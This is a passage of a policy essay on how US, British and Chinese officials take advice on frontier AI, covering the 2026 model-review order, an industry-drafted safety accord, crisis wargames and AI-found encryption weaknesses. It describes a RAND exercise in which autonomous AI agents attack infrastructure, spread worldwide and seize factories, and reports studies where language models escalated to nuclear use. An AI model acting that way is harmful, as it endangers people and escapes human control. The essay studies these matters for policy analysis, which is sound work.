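Observers disagreed about who had won. WIRED called the signing a victory for Wiles. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who works at the lobbying firm BGR, thought that Sacks had won the delay but lost on the substance, since Trump signed practically the same document. His comment appears in the firm's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the think tank CSIS, presented the signed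 version as proof that the administration still had little appetite for regulating AI. Cooksey is right that the wording barely changed, but whether Sacks lost on the substance depends on how much the shorter review period mattered.

### Whether the late call improved the order

Frazier and Rozenshtein, two legal scholars who wrote before the signing, thought the problem went beyond the loss of one order. They thought the administration had no reliable process for working through disagreements about frontier AI, so policy depended on whoever had spoken to Trump last. Without settled rules, officials would keep getting access to models through back channels, on terms that varied from case to case. When a dangerous model appeared, the White House would have to improvise under pressure and would probably overreach.

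They also acknowledged the draft's drawbacks. A company that submitted a model for 90 days might release it later than a competitor that did not. Officials who helped choose the trusted partners could favour some firms over others. CAISI might also have too few resources, since, as Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out, companies had recently released six models in three months.

If all such models stayed in review for the full period and two arrived each month, reviewers would have an average of six models to examine at any time under a 90-day limit (2 × 3) and two under a 30-day limit (2 × 1). The shorter limit would make the queue more manageable but give reviewers much less time to study each model before its maker passed it on.

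Sacks called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). This is a good argument for the late call, because a voluntary review finds no flaws if companies don't take part, and several AI executives had told WIRED that theirs might not be prepared to share models 90 days ahead. A 30-day review of models from most of the leading companies could well uncover more flaws than a 90-day review of models from only a few. A commentary from the Hoover Institution, a think tank, also judged the signed order better than the draft, but criticised the thinking behind the order.

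But the officials already knew about this objection. Industry representatives had asked them to cut the period from 90 days to 14, according to three of the people who spoke to Cai and colleagues. Sacks could have pressed the point during that week's review, when the people responsible for the order could have answered him. Instead, he called Trump when none of them was there to reply.

Sacks's other fear, that the review would become compulsory, is harder to dismiss. The licensing clause only limits how officials may read that section of the order, so a later president could still issue a stricter order, and the government could still use other powers. In June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, another think tank. This supports Sacks's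 worry about government control, but it also supports Frazier and Rozenshtein, because the government was again deciding case by case.

The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for the reviews in early August, about when the order required it, but did not publish it. Under the reported terms that Fortune (2026) described, submitted models would stay in high-security environments during the 30 days, with detailed records of who used them, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. If so, a review could be more disruptive than its length suggests, because the company's engineers might have to work without their best model. Some makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did not know whether they could take part.

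The late call did some good because Trump postponed the order instead of rejecting it. On 1 June Sacks met with Wiles and Bessent, who could answer him, and Trump approved a version that more of the industry would accept. The delay lasted only 12 days, but on 21 May White House aides did not know when Trump would sign, though they expected him to do so eventually, and some AI executives were unsure whether he would sign at all. Without pressure from Wiles and several AI companies, the delay might have been much longer.

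### A safety accord in about a week

The White House held a lunch for 31 guests on 29 September. They included Musk, Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Late that day Trump posted the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on his social network, Truth Social.

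The idea reportedly came from a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and talked with him. Gold (2026) first reported this in the Semafor article *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump. He sent round a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped win the guests' support for it.

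Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign*, reports that Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect. Two of the five said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. If these sources are right, government officials mainly revised a text that came from one of the companies it would apply to.

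The accord asks companies for four layers of controls on their frontier models. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists them as internal controls, internal audits, external audits and board scrutiny. The accord is voluntary, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that it was described as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord sets no penalties and no deadlines, even for a company's first audit.

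*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Bezos and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the lunch. This is a significant gap because both companies supply much of the computing power that other firms use to run their models.

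The accord has some advantages over the June order. The order covers only a model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, while an outside auditor could look for other dangers. Competing companies also agreed on the text in about a week, after months of disagreeing about government review. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

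Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. If it sought a law, Congress would begin from a text that Zuckerberg had largely written, which would give him the same advantage that Dick Cheney gained by shaping options early. House Speaker Mike Johnson would have a large say in whether the House passed such a law, and he was enthusiastic. *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026) records his prediction that the gathering would "go down as one of the most historic" ever.

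### Both decisions against George's list

Several of the malfunctions that Alexander George identified in presidential advice appear in these two decisions. Officials argued for weeks about who should test the models and how, then in May settled their differences without the president and brought him a finished text. Trump seems to have confronted the main objections only in the last hours before the ceremony. A president is easier to sway with a late argument if he has not heard it before, so Sacks's call was partly a symptom of poor preparation.

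The officials also relied on Sacks's agreement without checking how firm it was. They believed he was generally happy with the order, and they invited guests to the signing before they knew whether he would defend it or at least stay quiet. George's remedy would have been for Sacks to argue his case in front of Trump a week earlier, with Bessent there to answer. Something close to this happened on 1 June.

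In September, the more likely fault was that only the plan's supporters had examined its key assumption, that companies will control themselves without penalties or deadlines. A text that rival executives must agree on before lunch is unlikely to include options that most of them dislike, such as compulsory audits with published results. Someone in the government may have raised these points in private, since cabinet members attended the gathering and officials reportedly worked on the text.

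Zuckerberg described the document as one "that the whole industry could come to". Trump had reason to test that claim, because two of the largest companies in the room had not signed.

This use of George's list relies on anonymous accounts to reporters, some from people with an interest in the story. Officials who had spent weeks on the May draft would rather blame its collapse on an outsider's phone call than on their own failure to persuade Trump. George was also writing about choices between rival policies, whereas Trump gave up very little by signing a voluntary accord.

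Trump heard from companies on both sides before the June order. By the September lunch, Zuckerberg and Huang had already gathered support for their text, so Trump was less likely to hear what was wrong with it.

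## Who coordinates AI advice in Washington, London and Beijing

The White House team that handled the June order and the September accord had "taken shape on the fly", according to Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. David Sacks, Trump's first AI "czar", coordinated policy until late March 2026. Chief of staff Susie Wiles then took over without the title. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his new czar, and in November he replaced Wiles with Stephen Miller.

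Alexander George wanted a custodian to keep debates fair without promoting a policy. Sacks, Wiles and Clayton all had their own views about how far the government should supervise AI companies.

### From Sacks to Wiles

Sacks argued for light regulation while coordinating AI policy. He then moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside advisers. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in June that his ally Sriram Krishnan was also about to leave, and that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing their work inside the White House.

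Wiles is a political strategist who had not usually handled day-to-day AI policy. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), she listened to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's worries about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector, and she helped reopen communication with the company. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* says she was the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for about eight months, directing the many departments and agencies that worked on AI. By September, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

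Bessent's influence went well beyond his formal responsibilities. He did not oversee model testing, but he was the contact when Amazon raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models. One source told Axios that people saw him as "the more reasonable actor" compared with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had publicly shown disdain for Anthropic. CSIS noted that the June order let the Treasury lead the software clearinghouse but gave only consulting roles to the national cyber director's office and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security, which have much of the government's technical expertise.

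Wiles and Bessent wanted some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of it. An official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Rift Emerges Inside White House Over AI Regulation* said Wiles tried to keep to the middle but was "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road", meaning more worried about the risks.

A coordinator who favors one side can still hold fair meetings. Wiles also had the leverage that I. M. Destler thought George's custodian would lack, because a chief of staff can get the president's time and make cabinet members attend. But her opponents had a reason to go around her, and Sacks's call in May had already shown that they could.

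### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, saying its purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). The force's name follows an order he had signed five days earlier to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

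*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as the task force's leaders. Curi also describes Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, as a co-chair. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members.

The force has 120 days to do its work, or until about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Kupor told Curi that he would begin with the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. He thought the force might recommend that different federal agencies each regulate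 part of AI.

This is closer to George's system than anything the administration had before. The force brings scattered work together, includes officials who disagree, and has months instead of days to work. Bessent has the support of a large department, so he would not be a lone dissenter like George Ball. The sceptics have allies in several offices and benefit from Sacks's standing with Trump.

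But the task force may never properly consider some options. Kupor said it would work under Trump's explicit instructions that nothing should hold up innovation and that America must stay ahead. Trump has called fears that AI threatens humanity a hoax. *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Lotz and Curi, 2026) reports that Clayton said on television, shortly before his appointment, that nobody at the September lunch should think an American pause in development was "a good strategy". Some of the executives who met Trump had called for slower development, which is milder than a pause. The task force could reasonably reject both, but its report will be less useful to Trump if it doesn't work out the drawbacks of each and how the government would carry it out.

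### Clayton as custodian

Clayton has some good qualifications for the job. He is a lawyer and former federal prosecutor with no AI company to protect, and his intelligence post already involves coordinating 18 agencies. He told senators that AI was "not only an opportunity but a threat", so neither camp can easily claim him. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump has relied on him more and more.

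He also does several of the jobs that George thought a custodian should leave to others:

- **Policy adviser.** Clayton is the president's principal intelligence adviser, and as czar he leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy too, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.
- **Public spokesman.** On 22 November he appeared on three Sunday television programmes to explain a series of technology outages and to deny that they were coordinated or the work of a foreign state.
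- **Implementer.** Since late November he has also been acting national cyber director, so he coordinates the government's cybersecurity policy.

George's other forbidden role was watchdog of the president's personal power, and there is no public evidence that Clayton has taken it on.

A more serious problem is that Clayton will have to give Commerce and the intelligence agencies a fair hearing when they next disagree about model testing, as they did in the spring, even though he heads the intelligence community. That community includes the National Security Agency, which is also part of the Pentagon and whose director decides which models the June order covers.

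### A regulator run by the industry

The administration also considered creating a regulator that the companies would run themselves. Two people who had seen a draft executive order told The Information that it called for a self-regulatory organisation for the makers of the most advanced models (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Officials circulated the draft internally for several weeks, but the order stalled.

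American finance has had bodies like this for decades. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. Clayton knows the model well from chairing the commission during Trump's first term.

For AI, such a body could hire people from the industry who understand the models, and could change its technical rules faster than Congress can change a law. It could also punish companies that broke the rules, which the September accord does not. The main danger is that the largest companies would write rules that suit themselves and burden smaller rivals. Government supervision reduces this danger only if the supervisors can judge the rules for themselves, and the United States has few officials who can do so.

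Kupor and other officials have more confidence in securities law. They argue that outside audits and reports to company boards have legal consequences severe enough to rival ordinary regulation. A company that hid a bad audit from its investors might face expensive lawsuits. But securities law mainly protects investors, and a model could seriously harm other people while its maker's shareholders did well.

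### Who controls the testers

The US government's model-testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News. In April the department hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in.

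In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. But a senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, Commerce had not simply been trying to keep control of the centre to itself, though sharing control may still have gone badly.

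The Associated Press reported in November, citing two former government officials, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two sources wanted anonymity to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might politicise decisions on matters like cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the centre might change or tone down its findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

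The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had established the Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks, one of the main opponents of stricter oversight, joined that council, so he may help to write the report.

Both sides have a point about the centre. If only Commerce sees the test results, the government has the kind of siloed system that Tyler Jost links to serious mistakes. A president deciding on a release needs to hear directly from the testers, including about what they could not test. But it is a problem if the White House officials who want a particular answer also supervise the staff, especially if the arrangement is informal and nobody has written down whose instructions the staff should follow.

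Publishing the results would make such interference easier to spot, because outside experts could check them. But the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Congress was already asking why in August, before the reported move to the White House, so the move cannot be why it first stopped.

### What changed when Miller replaced Wiles

Republicans lost control of Congress in the November elections. A few days later, Trump announced that Miller would become chief of staff on 9 November and that Wiles would move to his political operation (Whisnant 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). Miller had been Wiles's deputy and made his name on immigration policy.

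Before the change, Wiles both directed the departments' work on AI and controlled much of the access to Trump. Clayton now does most of the coordinating, while Miller has more control over the president's schedule and papers. Clayton can prepare a balanced set of options, but he needs Miller's cooperation to make sure Trump considers them before hearing from a company executive. The change also left Bessent without an ally in the office best placed to help him.

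Miller probably gained some formal authority over AI too. CSIS noted that the June order gave Wiles a role in designating the models the government would review. Executive orders normally assign duties to an office rather than a person, so this role should have passed to Miller with the job.

Cairncross left within two weeks. He had held technical meetings with Anthropic's leaders during the summer, after Commerce's export controls had forced the company's models offline. Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that Miller had pushed for his departure, arguing that he lacked the credentials for the job. Two sources told Isenstadt and Curi that the departure was amicable, that Cairncross did not want to serve another two years, and that he was leaving in time for the Senate to confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January.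 Both accounts could be true, since it is easier to push out an official who is already thinking of leaving.

Trump first chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director. Within days he decided to nominate her for the permanent post, and Clayton became acting director, to serve until the Senate confirms her. A White House official said strong support for Davies had persuaded Trump.

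Former officials criticized the result. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) quotes one as saying that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place". Another expected the government to leave more of the public explanation to the companies. The administration replied that Clayton's new post was temporary and overlapped with his existing work, and that Trump had made cybersecurity a top priority.

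The turnover has also moved knowledge from government to industry. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, left in June and joined OpenAI in October. He knew how the White House had handled its spring negotiations, and his departure left it with one fewer person who could check what OpenAI told it.

Having Clayton in three posts may speed up decisions for a while, because he can settle some disputes between agencies himself. But he may do so before Trump hears about them, which was one of the faults on George's list. He also has much less time for each job. During the November outages he was overseeing the intelligence agencies, leading the task force, answering questions in Congress and speaking for the administration on television.

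### Britain's institute and the prime minister's adviser

Britain separates testing from coordination more clearly. The AI Security Institute, which began as a taskforce in 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies, and publishes research on the models' capabilities and risks. It is not a regulator and cannot block a release.

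The taskforce's first chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister as well as the technology secretary. That gave Rishi Sunak's government early access to people who understood frontier models. It also made official advice to the prime minister depend on a new unit whose technical judgement few others could challenge.

Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur and investor, wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, and then advised Prime Minister Keir Starmer on carrying it out. He openly advocated faster AI adoption. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser later that year. She could explain test results first-hand, but she was not an independent check on testing she helped to run.

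Neither of them had the custodian's job. In Britain, the natural custodian is the Cabinet Office. Its officials arrange ministerial meetings, circulate papers and record decisions. They can bring in the Treasury, the intelligence agencies and the business department, and they are not supposed to campaign for one side. This works only if the prime minister uses them. Tony Blair had a similar system in 2002 but settled most questions about Iraq outside it.

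A British prime minister can also make fewer decisions about AI alone, because the leading models mostly belong to American companies. In practice, the institute's access to those models depends on the companies' goodwill, so the companies have some influence over the evidence that reaches the prime minister.

### What is known about Beijing

The Chinese leadership reveals far less about how it takes advice. Xi Jinping chairs the Communist Party's cyberspace commission. Its office, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also regulates public AI services. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Chinese officials therefore handle many release decisions without involving Xi, and they have legal powers that the American reviewers lack.

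Other bodies have different priorities. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planner, promotes AI use throughout industry. In 2023 the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission to direct national research. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier who had previously run Xi's office, became its director, so the commission probably has good access to Xi.

The cyberspace regulator is the clearest case of a Chinese body that both coordinates and takes a side, because it serves the commission that discusses policy and also enforces the rules. The party's General Office, which manages the leaders' papers and meetings, is the closest thing to a gatekeeper. In 2023 Xi put it under Cai Qi, a trusted colleague who was also on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making group. A director that senior can make other officials cooperate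 but is unlikely to be neutral.

Outside experts reach the top leaders. The Politburo, the party's roughly two dozen most senior officials, held study sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025, each with a lecture by a leading computer scientist. According to the official account of the 2025 session, Xi called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Xi also met the heads of private companies in February 2025, including Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek.

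These accounts cover Xi's conclusions at length but contain little about the advice he received. They do not show whether the regulator and the economic planners argued in front of him, or whether either could see the other's evidence. China's many commissions could support an integrated system, in which officials check one another's claims, or they could equally serve to pass on decisions Xi has already made. Jost's study of Chinese crises ends in 2012, the year Xi became party leader, so it cannot show which description fits AI policy now.

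## Rehearsing an AI emergency

The officials who coordinate AI policy in Washington, London and Beijing usually have weeks or months to prepare a decision, but in an AI emergency they might have hours. Evidence about how they would cope comes from exercises, plans written for other emergencies, and the discovery of weaknesses in encryption that the American government made public in December 2026.

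### Robot Insurgency

In the spring of 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times with different players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Each group played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, whose cabinet-level members advise the president. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and each group had two hours to recommend a response.

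In the first round, a cyberattack has turned self-driving cars, drones and robots against people and disrupted water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and the intelligence agencies cannot identify the attacker. A week later, in the second round, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

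The players could not settle who was behind the attack in the first round, and the answer determined almost everything they wanted to do.

| If the attacker was | The players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and moving to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait |
| A terrorist group | Building a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
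| An AI system acting alone | Working with China at once to lock down networks |

A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so the players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might control, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. But the players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures, which means a president could face the strongest calls for drastic action when advisers knew the least about the situation.

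The players also doubted that the government could do much of what they recommended. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but this would need the cooperation of the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. AI companies also had much of the expertise needed to analyse the attacking system. Ideas for fighting back ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Some players wanted to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

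Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and seven of those officials had been principals. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other places. The third group had no principals, and nine of its 12 members were junior analysts. RAND's notetakers recorded themes rather than votes, so the results do not show whether experienced officials chose differently from the other players. The players also knew the exercise was about advanced AI, so they probably suspected a rogue system sooner than a real cabinet would.

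The exercise was better organised than most real crises in one respect. The facilitator had no policy to promote, and every player heard the same briefing at the same time. Nobody played the president, so no player could press a different view on the president beforehand.

### Later exercises and the official plans

Harding (2025) ran three wargames at CSIS about a large, deadly cyberattack on the United States. American governments had treated most earlier cyberattacks like crimes or natural disasters, and the researchers wanted to know whether deaths would lead officials to consider military retaliation. The researchers expected players to struggle to decide what kind of event they were facing, and CSIS concluded that a real crisis would probably bring dangerous confusion. *Responding to the Unknown*, an exercise run by the Institute for Security and Technology, also gave players an ambiguous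 situation. It began with unclear intelligence that an AI company might have lost control of a system, and later added signs of foreign interference.

In July 2026, members of two House committees played the US government in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a game set during a crisis over Taiwan in the summer of 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. Its training covered far more past operations than most human stand-ins know about. But the agent learned from China's past behavior, and Chinese leaders in a real crisis might do something new. The legislators would also be unlikely to take part in the first decisions of a real crisis, which would fall to the president and a few officials.

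The basic American plan for a serious cyberattack is Presidential Policy Directive 41, which Barack Obama signed in July 2016. It makes the FBI responsible for pursuing the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security for helping the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for assembling the intelligence. A White House group coordinates policy, and a temporary group manages the response to each major attack. The temporary group forms when the National Security Council's principals or their deputies order it, or when two or more agencies request it.

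The directive put the White House cybersecurity coordinator in charge of the policy group, but Trump's first administration abolished that post in 2018. The nearest successor is the national cyber director. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is also acting national cyber director until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies. In the meantime, he could end up both coordinating the response and supplying the evidence about who attacked.

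Obama's officials wrote the directive with human hackers in mind, and it creates no new legal power to make a company switch off a model. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to add AI to their procedures for handling cyber incidents. That would help with an attack on an AI system, but an AI system that spreads on its own raises harder questions, including whether to contact China.

In Britain, each kind of emergency has a lead department, and COBR brings ministers together when several departments are involved. SAGE can provide scientific advice, as it did on Covid-19. In an AI emergency, though, the AI Security Institute and AI companies would have much of the relevant knowledge.

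### The encryption warning of December 2026

Encryption protects bank logins, private messages and much else by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in any useful time. In 2026, AI models that their makers had not yet released found weaknesses in some of that mathematics. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gives the fullest account of what happened before the public knew, without naming his sources. Together with the official statements, it suggests the following order:

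- **From the summer:** Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google tell the NSA and the Commerce Department's model-testing centre about their progress. The administration asks them to pause the work. It is unclear whether all of them do.
- **16 November:** Anthropic shares a separate set of results with several outside cryptographers.
- **30 November:** Anthropic publishes those separate results, and the cryptographers publish an assessment.
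- **2 December:** The NSA and two other government bodies reveal that AI companies have privately disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use. Eight technology companies support the government's advice.
- **3 December:** British officials confirm that an undisclosed discovery exists.
- **5 December:** Anthropic and OpenAI say publicly that they each found weaknesses.

The decision to warn the public therefore took months rather than hours. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Their willingness to report is encouraging, because officials probably could not have found the weaknesses themselves. But according to VandeHei, the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected. He does not say when anyone told Trump.

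### Who could check the claim

On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind several new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 members mostly work at universities, could read the results in full and published an independent opinion the same day. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and, against the current standards, vastly more computation than the best attacks already known. The group recommended continuing the move to those standards.

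Outsiders could not examine the withheld findings and had to guess at them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understood that the experts who knew about the findings had promised secrecy and would lose access to information if they spoke. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he told people to assume that two of the most common kinds of encryption were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the warning. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda tried to infer what had been discovered from the methods the NSA wanted organisations to remove.

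Some claims of this kind are easy to check without revealing the method. An official could create a new pair of keys, give the company only the public one, and ask it to forge a signature that should require the private one. A successful forgery would show that the company could break the system. The cryptographer Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) similarly distinguishes complete attacks, which anyone can test by running the code, from subtler improvements, which may need both a computer-checked proof and human experts to confirm that the proof addresses the right question.

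In VandeHei's account, the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they might with enough computing power. If so, they could not settle the matter by forging a signature, and officials had to judge the mathematics and how much computing power an attack would need. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to do this. That makes the president dependent on one organisation, and the NSA has its own interests, because it breaks codes as well as protecting American ones. Soghoian raises the possibility that it already knew about the weaknesses and had kept them secret, though he has no evidence of this.

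The separate discoveries at two rival companies, and the British confirmation, make it unlikely that the government was reacting to a mistake, but they don't show how soon an attacker could use the weaknesses.

### Mixed messages and a request to pause

The government's first statements differed in urgency. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that one said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. NIST, the civilian standards agency, said almost nothing until late the next day. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described a "messy and confusing" process in which people filled the gaps with increasingly dire speculation. The confusion also spread to markets,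 according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*.

Withholding the details made sense because naming a weak method could help attackers before defenders had replaced it. But the two official statements were compatible. Replacing encryption takes years, so organisations may need to start at once even if nobody can attack them yet. Officials had had months since the summer to prepare a single statement explaining this. Kennedy's ExComm had only six days of secrecy in 1962 and used them to compare its options.

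The discovery also made the official timetable out of date. In June, Trump had given agencies until 2035 to finish changing their encryption, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to change theirs by mid-2027.

The argument over the pause is harder to settle. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research and use it to break encryption. The companies replied in their joint statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this work, that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. The NSA is considering tighter restrictions, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). A pause helps most if China is far behind and could catch up by stealing the work, and least if Chinese researchers are already close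 to the same discovery. Trump would have to decide using secret evidence from the agency that wants restrictions and technical advice from the companies that oppose them.

VandeHei adds that the NSA has made companies hold back several other models and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He approves of how the government handled the encryption findings. That approach may well have prevented harm, but secrecy makes it hard for Congress or outside experts to tell whether the agency delays the right models.

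### Language models as advisers

An official with an hour to brief a president is likely to ask a language model to summarise reports or suggest options. Several studies have tested what advice models give in simulated crises.

An early comparison, *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024), gave the same crisis to a committee of people and a committee run by OpenAI's GPT-4. In the scenario, an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese forces stop other ships from helping it. The study used only one committee of each kind, so any difference between them could be due to chance or to the particular people who took part.

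*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) used a much larger sample. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models then simulated the same teams. The models' responses broadly matched the experts', but they differed significantly on particular actions and could be more aggressive. When the models simulated a discussion among the players, it was implausibly harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result. An official who asks a model to act out a debate among advisers may therefore get something closer to groupthink than to George's multiple advocacy.

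Jensen and colleagues at CSIS (2025) tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios and found that some recommended escalation much more readily than others. The choice of model may therefore matter in the same way as the choice between a hawkish and a dovish adviser, but the president may not know which model an adviser used.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games, and no model chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is a bad sign for advice in an emergency. But the models were playing to win a game in which nobody could die, and an official would more often ask a model for analysis than let it decide. The study also had no human group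 for comparison. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the results are a reason to test current models but don't predict how they would behave.

### When everyone consults the same model

Suppose that twelve advisers each estimate the chance that an attack will spread, and that each estimate has a typical error of *s* percentage points. If the correlation between any two advisers' errors is *r*, the typical error of their average is

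*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/12)

If *s* is 20 and the advisers think independently (*r* = 0), their average is typically wrong by about 6 points. If they all rely on the same model and *r* rises to 0.6, it is typically wrong by about 16. The president might reasonably feel confident after hearing twelve people agree, but their agreement would be worth little more than one or two independent opinions.

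Using several models helps less than it seems to. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. They found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random picks among three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

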